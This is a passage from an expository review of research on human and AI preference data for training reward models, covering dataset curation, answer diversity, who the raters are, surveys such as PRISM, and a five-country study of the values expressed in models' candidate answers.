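| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
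| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The third row uses fewer pairs than the first, so its advantage of almost seven points must come from curation. When Liu and colleagues added another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage, the model did not beat the one trained on the starting set. Yet training on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version of the dataset, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

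Adding more data helped once the data was curated, but the effect of size alone is harder to measure. Each round added pairs, but it also targeted the current model's mistakes and improved the models that did the filtering. In the final dataset, adding pairs from the 14 million rejects with their preference labels reversed raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This step both added comparisons and corrected labels.

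"Human guidance" also covers raters working with different amounts of information. In a smaller experiment, the same raters judged three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, training on their judgments raised the starting reward model's score by 0.4 points, less than the existing difference of up to 0.6 points between the sets. The gain was 1.1 points when raters also had descriptions of the task and what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points with the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving raters better information, which would matter most when a persuasive answer contains an error.

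Combining sources did not produce a similar improvement. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on each of about 40 public preference datasets and on all of them together. The model trained on the combination averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for the best single dataset. The difference is too small to show that combining the datasets hurt, but the much greater variety of sources clearly did not help on average. The datasets also had different strengths. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes scored highest of all on a benchmark of human preferences, but averaged only 61.7 across the seven benchmarks.

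The better reward model also led to a better policy. Before reinforcement learning, a Llama model averaged 33.2 across four chat benchmarks. Training it with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised its average to 40.9, while training it with an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model raised it only to 34.4. A reward model's own score still depended on the model it was built from. Of two 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same 26 million pairs, the one built from Llama averaged 85.8 and the one built from Qwen averaged 79.3.

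The filtering may have a drawback that these scores don't measure. If 60% of people honestly prefer answer A and the human-trained reward model also ranks A higher, the filter removes or reverses the other 40% of the labels. The dataset then records unanimous support for A, which amplifies the majority preference before fine-tuning begins.

Liu and colleagues asked people to check a sample of the filter's decisions. The checkers agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals, compared with 71% and 60% when two older reward models did the filtering. This is strong evidence that the filter corrected many mistakes. But because the check measured agreement with typical human judgments, removing a minority preference would also look like a correction. It also could not reveal any bias that the checkers shared with the people who guided the curation.

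### Large and consistent differences

Another way to curate is to keep only pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to measure the score gap between the answers in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest gaps. "Consistent" in the title means that the gaps are similar in size, not that the raters agree or that the prompts cover similar topics.

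Their argument starts from the fact that most pairs have a single label. If an answer would win with probability p, training on one recorded win treats that probability as 1. For a pair with score gap Δ, the resulting error in the loss is (1 − p) × Δ. Lin and colleagues average its square over the dataset and obtain

[variance of p + (1 − average p)²] × average of Δ²

The first factor is small when p is high and similar across pairs, which is their reason for preferring large, consistent gaps.

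The formula treats the two factors as independent, but in the Bradley-Terry model p depends on Δ. For a single pair, the squared error is zero when the answers are equally good, largest when Δ is about 1.3, and small again when Δ is large. The derivation is therefore a weak reason to discard the closest pairs, and the case for doing so depends mainly on the experimental results.

Lin and colleagues started from three language models and trained reward models on the top 40% to 90% of pairs, with random subsets of the same size as a control. They kept the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness comparisons fixed, then ran PPO with each reward model. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each policy's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset.

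| Starting model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (top 40%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (top 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (top 50%) |

Lin and colleagues chose the best subsets after seeing the results, so those subsets look slightly better than they are. But large-gap subsets beat random ones at nearly every size. Held-out accuracy was similar for both, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the benefit. The selected data produced larger score gaps, which may have given PPO a stronger signal.

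Much of the improvement probably came from removing bad labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each of 512 pairs 12 times. Its judgments matched the recorded labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. The experiment cannot separate the effect of large gaps from that of consistent ones, because selecting the top pairs both raised the average gap and reduced the variation.

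Selecting too strictly also hurt performance, which generally peaked when the developers kept 50% to 60% of the pairs and declined when they kept fewer. Lin and colleagues suspect that the comparisons left after strict selection taught an oversimplified preference. Close comparisons are sometimes noise, but they can also contain the only information about finer distinctions, such as whether a correct answer should be brief.

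### When more varied answers help

Developers can make candidate answers more varied by sampling more answers from one model or by using several models. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared the two approaches by fine-tuning policies with DPO on the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback. One strong existing reward model labeled the answer pairs, so the results concern the choice of answers and not the training of a new reward model.

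The first experiment compared answers from the model being tuned with UltraFeedback's answers from other models. Llama-3.1-8B's own answers gave better results on math (by 5.7 percentage points) and coding (by 7.0 points). The other models' answers did better on creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3 points). An equal mixture of the two did best overall, with the number of pairs held fixed.

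Li and Khashabi then tried to get the same benefit by making the one model's answers more varied. They either raised the sampling temperature or repeatedly asked the model for an answer different from its earlier ones. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2.0 and are corrected for length. The last column is the average score the labeling reward model gave the training answers.

| Source of answers | Win rate after DPO | Average answer score |
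|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 26.9% | −9.44 |
| Temperature 2 | 26.8% | −10.56 |
| Temperature 3 | 26.2% | −10.77 |
| Prompts asking for different answers | 21.4% | −10.75 |
| Equal mixture of own and other models' answers | 29.4% | −3.39 |

The model won 24.4% of the time before this training, so asking for different answers made it worse than no preference training. Raising the temperature did less harm. Li and Khashabi read the answers and found that most were varied but of lower quality. Even when correctly labeled, a comparison between two poor answers provides little information about the good answers a developer wants the policy to give.

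The mixture's success is not clear evidence that variety helps either, because its answers also scored much higher. Keeping only the best 40% of the other models' pairs before mixing improved results further, which again suggests that quality mattered.

However, better answers alone do not ensure useful preference data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) varied which language models supplied the candidate answers, then tuned policies with DPO. Using only the 15 largest of 30 models substantially hurt performance, while using the 15 smallest worked reasonably well. A pool of the five largest and five smallest was competitive with all 30. The large models' answers may have been too similar in quality for comparisons to be informative. This could also explain the benefit of large gaps in HH-RLHF.

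Together, these experiments suggest that extra variety helps when it creates informative differences between answers, when raters can judge those differences reliably, and when some of the answers are good enough for the policy to imitate. It hurts when it mostly adds poor answers or unreliable labels. Varying the quality of answers also doesn't ensure variety in values, because a strong and a weak answer may both reflect the same outlook. Negatively correlated sampling addresses the lack of variety in values by generating sets of answers meant to differ from one another.

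The experiments provide much less evidence about variety among raters. None of the language-model experiments compared a narrow group of people with a broad one while keeping the prompts and answers fixed. *PrefMoE* (2026) used labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people with the same training settings, but the task was simulated robot movement. The larger groups brought more label noise as well as more varied preferences, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

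## Surveys of who supplies the judgments

Researchers have rarely varied the raters in a training run, although they can vary the labels, the answers and the starting model. Most of what they know about raters comes from developers' descriptions of their own workforces and from surveys that ask many different people to judge AI answers or other texts.

### The first datasets

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their early raters in some detail. Both companies relied on small groups but selected them in nearly opposite ways.

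OpenAI found its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. OpenAI tested how closely candidates matched its researchers in ranking answers and flagging sensitive content. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of developers' public documents, reports that about 75% of these contractors were under 35 and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

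A test like this screens out careless people, but it also screens out careful people whose preferences differ from the researchers'. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters therefore partly reflects how OpenAI chose them, and is a poor guide to how often people in general would agree.

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic recruited US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later on Upwork. It kept the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping this would make the data more diverse. About 68% of these raters were White, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. They also wrote the prompts, so the same people determined which topics came up and which answers were preferred. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and marked the more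 harmful of two answers.

With so few raters, chance alone can make the group unrepresentative. If 60% of a population firmly prefers one style of answer, a random group of 40 people still has about a 7% chance of having a majority that prefers the other style. Collecting more comparisons from the same 40 people will not correct this. A minority making up 2% of the population would be missing from about 45% of such groups. Neither company drew a random sample, so the real errors could be larger.

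The open-source project OpenAssistant relied on a far larger group, with more than 13,000 volunteers contributing to its dataset, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023). The dataset covers 35 languages, though about half of the data is in English. A group this large has almost no sampling error, but its members chose to take part, and recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not make the group more representative of the general public.

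### What developers disclose

Chalkidis looked for the same kind of information in the documents that five companies had published about six families of models by August 2025.

| Model family | Who the raters were | Where the prompts came from | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | About 40 contractors for InstructGPT; nothing from GPT-4 on | Mostly OpenAI customers; nothing from GPT-4 on | Tens of thousands of prompts for InstructGPT; nothing from GPT-4 on |
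| Claude (Anthropic) | US workers in 2022; later only that "data work platforms" manage them | Written by the raters in 2022; nothing later | About 160,000 in 2022; nothing later |
| Llama (Meta) | No numbers or demographics | Written by the raters for Llama 2 | About 1.4 million for Llama 2 |
| Gemini (Google) | Diversity considered for "certain" projects | Chosen to cover safety policies and uses | Nothing |
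| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Possibly selected for variety and complexity | Nothing |
| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Nearly all the published detail concerns models from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis suggests as possible reasons that companies may be guarding trade secrets, that their reports now focus on reasoning and other new abilities, and that AI feedback has taken over part of the work. The missing information prevents outsiders from checking whether today's raters are a narrow group. It does not show that they are, because a company could recruit widely without saying so.

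The early figures may also be out of date. Since 2023, journalists have reported that companies outsource much of this work to poorer countries, though none of the documents in the audit acknowledge this. Young American graduates may therefore no longer do most of the rating, and the raters' bias may lean in a different direction.

Knowing who the raters are only partly shows whose judgments the data contain. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that project managers and clients often decide which values annotators should apply. For example, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The two sets of ratings could therefore differ even if the contractors' own preferences stayed the same.

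Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public collections are the HelpSteer datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. Even a fairly small contract with a data vendor can cost around $500,000, and its terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data. Many new teams avoid the expense by using AI raters or reward models that others have trained.

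### How far AI has replaced human raters

Outsiders can tell how many of a reward model's preference judgments came from people and how many from AI only if the developer publishes the figures. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a breakdown for a 72-billion-parameter reward model that NVIDIA used to train reasoning models. Its 82,000 preference pairs include about 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, both judged by people, which together make up about 56% of the total.

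Neither people nor AI models judged the individual answers in the remaining pairs. The developers had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite prompts so that they were slightly off topic. A stronger model answered the altered prompt, a weaker one answered the original, and the developers recorded the weaker model's answer as the better one. These pairs can teach a reward model that an answer should address the question, which hardly anyone disputes, but they contain little information about the preferences on which people differ.

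Other developers use AI as the rater. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the new comparisons for Tulu 3, a family of open models. For Qwen 2, a reward model picked the best and worst of several answers, and Alibaba used the two as a training pair.

People still influence the judgments when AI raters replace them, because an AI rater has usually learned some of its preferences from earlier human comparisons. A small group's choices could therefore affect many later models, and documentation that lists only the AI rater would omit that group.

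### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public survey of raters. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The UK and US samples, with quotas of at least 300 people each, roughly matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 national studies and set quotas to give each region a similar share. Some participants later returned for PRISM-X, a test of personalization.

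Participants answered questions about their background and what they wanted from AI. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to each opening message. Participants rated every reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued talking to the model they had rated highest.

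Kirk and colleagues gave raters no guidelines about what makes a reply good. They told the models to use no more than 50 words, so that length would not sway the ratings. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies, and it links each rating to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it.

In the questionnaire, people largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. A narrow group of raters might therefore be adequate for judging whether writing is clear, but not for judging answers about religion or politics.

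Participants' backgrounds also affected what they talked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Kirk and colleagues tested the links between identity and topic, accounting for the type of conversation, and found that 11% were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. So when raters write their own prompts, as they did for HH-RLHF and Llama 2, recruiting different people changes which topics the data covers as well as the labels.

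Most topics still attracted a mixture of people. The researchers grouped similar prompts, and in 84% of the groups, the participants were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. One set of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Even when people asked essentially the same question, they often preferred different replies.

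### How the sample changes which model wins

Kirk and colleagues then ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, with equal numbers of each conversation type. The ranking depended on which people were included. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven places among those in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa.

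Some of this movement is probably noise, because each region supplied only part of the sample. In repeated random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, the top ten models were nearly tied. Results also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. A developer who compared two groups of raters without controlling for their prompts could easily mistake a difference in topics for a difference in preferences.

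The same problem affects a comparison with Chatbot Arena, where GPT models ranked significantly higher than they did in PRISM. Chatbot Arena's voters were probably different kinds of people, but they also asked more about coding and other practical tasks. PRISM's 50-word limit may also have contributed to the difference in rankings.

In a second experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample, had each group select the model it rated highest on average, and measured how satisfied various parts of the population would be with it. They also drew groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people, or only of people aged 45 and over.

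Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size. For any given level of satisfaction, the men's choice was at least as likely to fall below it as the representative group's choice.

Groups of 100 white people, however, seemed to do slightly better than representative groups on average satisfaction across the whole US sample, although non-white participants were worse off. Because most of the sample was white, a choice that suited white participants could raise the average even while it lowered everyone else's satisfaction. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the all-white group was better to consult.

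No model came close to suiting everyone. People who saw the most popular model in the US sample alongside three others chosen at random picked it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Its share would be lower against all 20 competitors at once.

These results show that the choice of raters can change which finished model looks best, but Kirk and colleagues did not train a reward model on each group's ratings, so they did not measure how much that choice changes a reward model. The models also date from 2023, when differences in basic competence may have been easier to notice. If current models are closer in quality, differences in taste might decide more of the comparisons.

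### Representative samples and varied ones

A "diverse" set of raters can mean a representative one, in which each group has the same share as in the population, or a varied one, which includes many kinds of people whatever their shares. PRISM's UK and US samples are approximately representative, while its samples from elsewhere aim for variety.

A representative sample may include too few members of a small group to measure their preferences precisely. If a minority makes up 2% of the population, a representative sample of 300 contains about six of its members. An estimate of the share of that minority who prefer a given answer would then have a margin of error of about 40 percentage points. Recruiting 100 members would cut the margin to about 10 points.

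But a simple average over this larger sample would give the minority far more weight than its share of the population. PRISM has the same problem on a larger scale. Its UK and US samples make up at least 40% of participants, although the two countries have about 5% of the world's population. The average of all PRISM ratings therefore does not estimate what the world prefers, or even what English speakers prefer. A researcher would have to reweight the groups to estimate either, and reweighting cannot add people who were never eligible, such as those who speak no English.

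Even a perfectly representative sample does not ensure that judgments are pooled fairly, because the majority can still prevail. With a varied sample, the developer can see that a minority disagrees, but still has to decide how much that disagreement should count.

### How much demographics explain

Two recent studies suggest that raters' age, gender and nationality predict only a limited part of their choices.

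Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas with the help of a language model. Each offered two courses of action, such as admitting fear to a worried team or hiding it. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 judged which action was preferable. The researchers then calculated how often each demographic group chose the action that expressed a given trait.

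| Trait | England | US | Other countries | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 43% | 43% | 41% |

Men and women differed by no more than two percentage points on any trait. The largest gap between age groups was on empathy, where 18- to 34-year-olds chose the empathetic action 47% of the time and 45- to 54-year-olds chose it 41% of the time.

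These averages could still hide disagreement. Two groups might each choose the empathetic action in 42% of dilemmas, but in different dilemmas. Ruling this out would require comparing the groups' choices one dilemma at a time, which is hard with only ten raters per dilemma. The study also contains little evidence about culture, because people from outside England and the US supplied only about 7% of the ratings. And its raters chose between actions, whereas raters in RLHF choose between full answers, which also differ in tone and detail.

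For a more direct test of prediction, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had made 147,297 judgments of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The researchers trained a Llama model to predict each person's rating, using the kind of numerical output layer that reward models use. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number identifying the rater.

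For new texts rated by people in the training data, demographic information improved predictions a little, and the rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For people who were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues worked out why demographics had seemed to help. The gains came mainly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. The combination identified each of these people, so the model could learn that person's habits from it. There was no consistent gain for combinations that many people shared. The model had mostly learned to recognize individuals and had learned hardly anything about how groups differ.

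All the raters in these datasets were from the US, so the result is little help in understanding differences between countries. The model may also have missed patterns that a larger dataset would reveal, and at least one earlier experiment found demographics more useful than ID numbers. But the result is good evidence against assuming that a demographic profile can replace a person's own choices. A developer who asks an AI model to rate answers "as a 60-year-old woman" is relying on the sort of link that the trained models did not find.

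Group differences can matter in training even when they barely help predict individual choices. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer answer A. Knowing a person's group lets a researcher predict that person's choice correctly only 55% of the time. But a reward model trained only on the first group would favor A, and one trained only on the second would favor the alternative. If the base policy produces both answers equally often, the exact solution at an optimization pressure of β = 10 (a KL penalty weight of 0.1) produces A about 88% of the time with the first reward model and 12% with the second.

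Developers therefore have reason to recruit raters from more than one group, even if demographics explain little about any single rater. Recording a pseudonymous ID for each rater is also worthwhile, and probably more useful than a demographic profile alone, because it helps researchers distinguish firm disagreement between raters from inconsistent choices by the same rater.

### Raters' temporary states

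The same person may also judge differently from day to day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 proposal, suggests that stressful working conditions could shift raters' choices in a consistent direction. Raters who spend long periods reading about abuse or self-harm might come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support over answers that move on to practical help. A reward model would then learn that preference as if it were a stable judgment of quality.

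Conditions that many raters share would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters work in clusters of n people whose judgments have a correlation of ρ within each cluster, then N raters are worth only about

N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about 48. The correlation here is an assumed figure, since nobody has measured it among RLHF raters. A lower correlation would make the average preference more precise, but it would not remove a shift that affected most raters in the same direction.

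There is no direct evidence for this hypothesis yet. Evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers see disturbing material all day. It is unclear how often the people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions, or whether strain changes their choices.

The proposal includes a pilot study in which three successive versions of a Tulu 3 model would each answer 200 prompts five times. The pilot would test whether software can reliably measure features such as how early an answer offers emotional support. It could not show that rater strain caused any difference between the versions, because their training data and methods also differ.

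A more direct test would compare the same raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical safeguards. Companies could also check whether raters' preference for unconditional support grows with their exposure to distressing prompts. They would need records of what each rater saw and chose over time, which they do not publish.

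## A five-country study of the answers people are offered

Even a representative group of raters can give a misleading picture of what people want, because raters choose only among the answers they see. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws comfort from their faith, and others a secular reply about giving themselves time to heal. If the language model that writes the candidate replies produces only secular ones, religious raters can only choose the one they dislike least. The dataset will then contain no comparisons that include a religious reply, however many religious raters are recruited.

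*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a large study from Meta. The researchers argue that work on preference data has largely overlooked the choice of candidate answers, although survey researchers have known for decades that the options offered can change a poll's result.

The problem is less serious if the model rarely gives the missing answer than if it never does. If the model gives a religious reply once in 50 draws, four independent draws include at least one about 8% of the time. A dataset with 100,000 sets of four replies would contain about 8,000 useful sets, but a dataset with a dozen prompts about grief might contain none. The damage depends on how uniform the candidates are and how many people want something else. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure both.

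### What people chose

The survey relied on two value dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes. The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasize religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while secular-rational values put more weight on reason, individual autonomy and social change. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values emphasize economic and physical security and are associated with low levels of trust and tolerance. Self-expression values emphasize environmental protection, acceptance of foreigners and LGBTQ+ people, gender equality and a say in public decisions.

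Zhang and colleagues chose these after an exploratory study with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants judged ten sets of answers and wrote the replies they would prefer to four more prompts. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions separated participants' preferences better than individualism or views on gender roles did.

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the US. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers selected the other three by hand from answers the same model had written to reflect different values. Usually, two of these represented opposite ends of a dimension of values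 and the third fell in between. About 70% of the prompts used the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

In one prompt, a user asked for help talking to their mother. The traditional answer said that a parent deserves obedience and gratitude, and the secular-rational answer treated the conversation as a problem to analyze. The balanced answer recommended being honest and respecting the mother's boundaries.

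A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average over their choices. In every country, the scores clustered around the middle, with many people toward each of the four corners. Scores were similar across countries, even though Inglehart and Welzel developed the dimensions from answers that differed between countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday requests do not bring out those differences the way questions about God or abortion do.

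Chance is another possible explanation, because each score is based on very few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the prompts were split evenly. The main analysis also excludes prompts where the participant picked the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. That leaves a typical American with about three choices per dimension. If everyone picked at random among the three curated answers, about 14% of people in every country would land in each corner.

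Some of the spread surely reflects real values, but the scores alone do not show how much. A better test would split each person's prompts in half and check whether the person leaned the same way in both halves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends similar checks before researchers treat a recorded choice as a preference, because people may have no preference or may form one on the spot from whatever stands out. That risk seems high when people judge answers to questions they did not ask.

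Leaving out the default answer also removes evidence that many people liked it. People chose it 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude it, because it usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so those values often had two of the four options. With the default included, people's scores lean toward self-expression but remain balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

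Some of the curated answers also fit their dimensions only loosely. For a question about what to have for dinner, the survival answer suggests a quick pasta or stir-fry, while the self-expression answer encourages the user to indulge their cravings. Someone may pick the pasta because they are short of time, not because they hold survival values. For "What capabilities do you have?", two answers are labelled secular-rational and none is labelled traditional, so nobody could express a traditional preference on that prompt.

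### How the models compared

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer from the survey. The researchers scored the answers on the same scale as people's choices, averaged the scores over the prompts, and repeated the process 20 times for each model.

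In English, nearly all the average answers favored secular-rational and self-expression values. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but varied more, and some models' answers in Hindi shifted toward traditional and survival values. Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably broaden the range of values, because it makes word choice more random without necessarily changing the values expressed.

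Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each of two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both, so a single unusually low model score would raise the figure. The 41% doesn't measure the share of people who would be satisfied with a model or the share of prompts on which a model gives the preferred answer.

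The figure also compares people's averages over a handful of choices with models' averages over all the relevant prompts, and averages over fewer choices vary more even if the underlying preferences are identical. About 40% of the random pickers in the earlier example would count as matched if both cutoffs were 0.5, which is close to the edge of the corner where the models fell. The 41% is therefore weak evidence that the other 59% of people want something the models do not provide.

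The judge adds some uncertainty. Its labels matched the researchers' on 80% to 84% of comparisons for the traditional dimension and 88% to 91% for the survival dimension, depending on the language. But these tests used the curated answers, which the researchers chose partly because they were clearly distinct. Ordinary answers are longer and differ more subtly, so the judge may be less accurate on them.

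It also recorded which way an answer leaned but not how far. The judge almost never declared a tie in this part of the study, so an answer slightly more secular than the balanced one scored the same as a strongly secular answer. Models could therefore fall in one corner even if most people would call their answers balanced.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users, also found that different models often gave remarkably similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute some of that evidence. A reanalysis did not support the best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time reportedly produced just two clusters of answers. Much of the measured similarity also arose because the answers addressed the same prompt. Some similarity remained after a fairer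 comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the larger claim is true.

### Asking for four answers at once

Raters usually see at most four answers, so Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a set of four included each kind of value. When they drew the answers independently, 15% of sets contained at least one traditional answer and 30% contained at least one survival answer, averaged across models.

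Zhang and colleagues then asked each model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values," without naming any values. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, and also rose for the other two. They call this method negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely to appear in the same set.

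GPT-4o's answers to a user who is procrastinating and wants to chat show the difference. Four answers sampled independently all begin with "Of course!" and ask much the same question. In the set GPT-4o wrote together, one answer treats procrastination as a sign that the user needs a break, another suggests talking through the task, and a third proposes starting with five minutes of work.

Drawing more independent answers would be an inefficient substitute. If every prompt had the same chance of a traditional answer, and 15% of four-answer sets contained at least one, then about 4% of individual answers would be traditional. A developer would need to draw about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of getting a traditional one, and more if traditional answers appeared on only some prompts.

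Comparing the 4% with people's choices also gives a rough check on whether models offer such answers too rarely. Americans rejected the default 39% of the time. If they divided those choices evenly among the curated answers, they chose the traditional one about 13% of the time. The same calculation gives about 22% for Indians. These numbers depend on the judge and on the curated answers, but they suggest that people choose traditional answers more often than independent sampling offers them. They also suggest that the default answer suits many people on many everyday prompts.

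Schaeffer and colleagues doubt parts of the diagnosis but support prompting as a remedy. They found that it reliably increased the measured diversity of models' answers, which contradicts a claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that the solution has to come from training. Even with prompting, though, four in ten of the sets in Meta's study had no traditional answer, and nearly half had no survival answer.

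### Training on varied candidates

The next experiment tested whether more varied candidate answers help a model learn a preference. Zhang and colleagues used 5,463 of PRISM's opening prompts for training and 608 for testing. They compared three sources of candidates: independent draws from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and sets of four answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote together.

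For each of the four values, this experiment used a version of the GPT-4o judge instead of human raters. The judge picked the answer in each set that best expressed the value, to simulate a person who always prefers it. Zhang and colleagues then tried four ways of getting Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to follow that preference.

Prompt steering puts ten training prompts and their preferred answers into the model's instructions, leaving the model unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the preferred answers. DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are both applied after supervised fine-tuning. DPO uses the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

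The same judge measured how often the adapted model's answers expressed the target value more strongly than the original model's, so 50% means no change. The table gives the results of DPO with the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, original PRISM answers | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
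| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

The answers written together gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was prompt steering toward survival values with the smaller model, where they reached 42.8%, compared with 49.4% for the original PRISM answers. Across the three fine-tuning methods, win rates with the answers written together ranged from 55% to 96%, and about 30% of them were below 70%. Independent sampling sometimes worked too, with a best result of 67.6% for self-expression with the smaller model.

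Varied candidates helped even with values that ordinary answers already express. The theory of coverage predicts this when the ordinary answers differ little from one another. It also explains why using 21 models helped so little. Switching models changes an answer's style, but raters still cannot compare outlooks if all the models share the same one.

None of the methods trained a separate reward model, so the evidence about reward models is indirect. DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons, comes closest to training one. In GRPO, the reward came from the judge, which compared the policy's new answer with a randomly chosen candidate from the dataset. The candidates may have affected the results mainly through the earlier supervised fine-tuning. If a policy's attempts at a prompt all express the same values, the judge rewards them equally and GRPO has no difference to reinforce.

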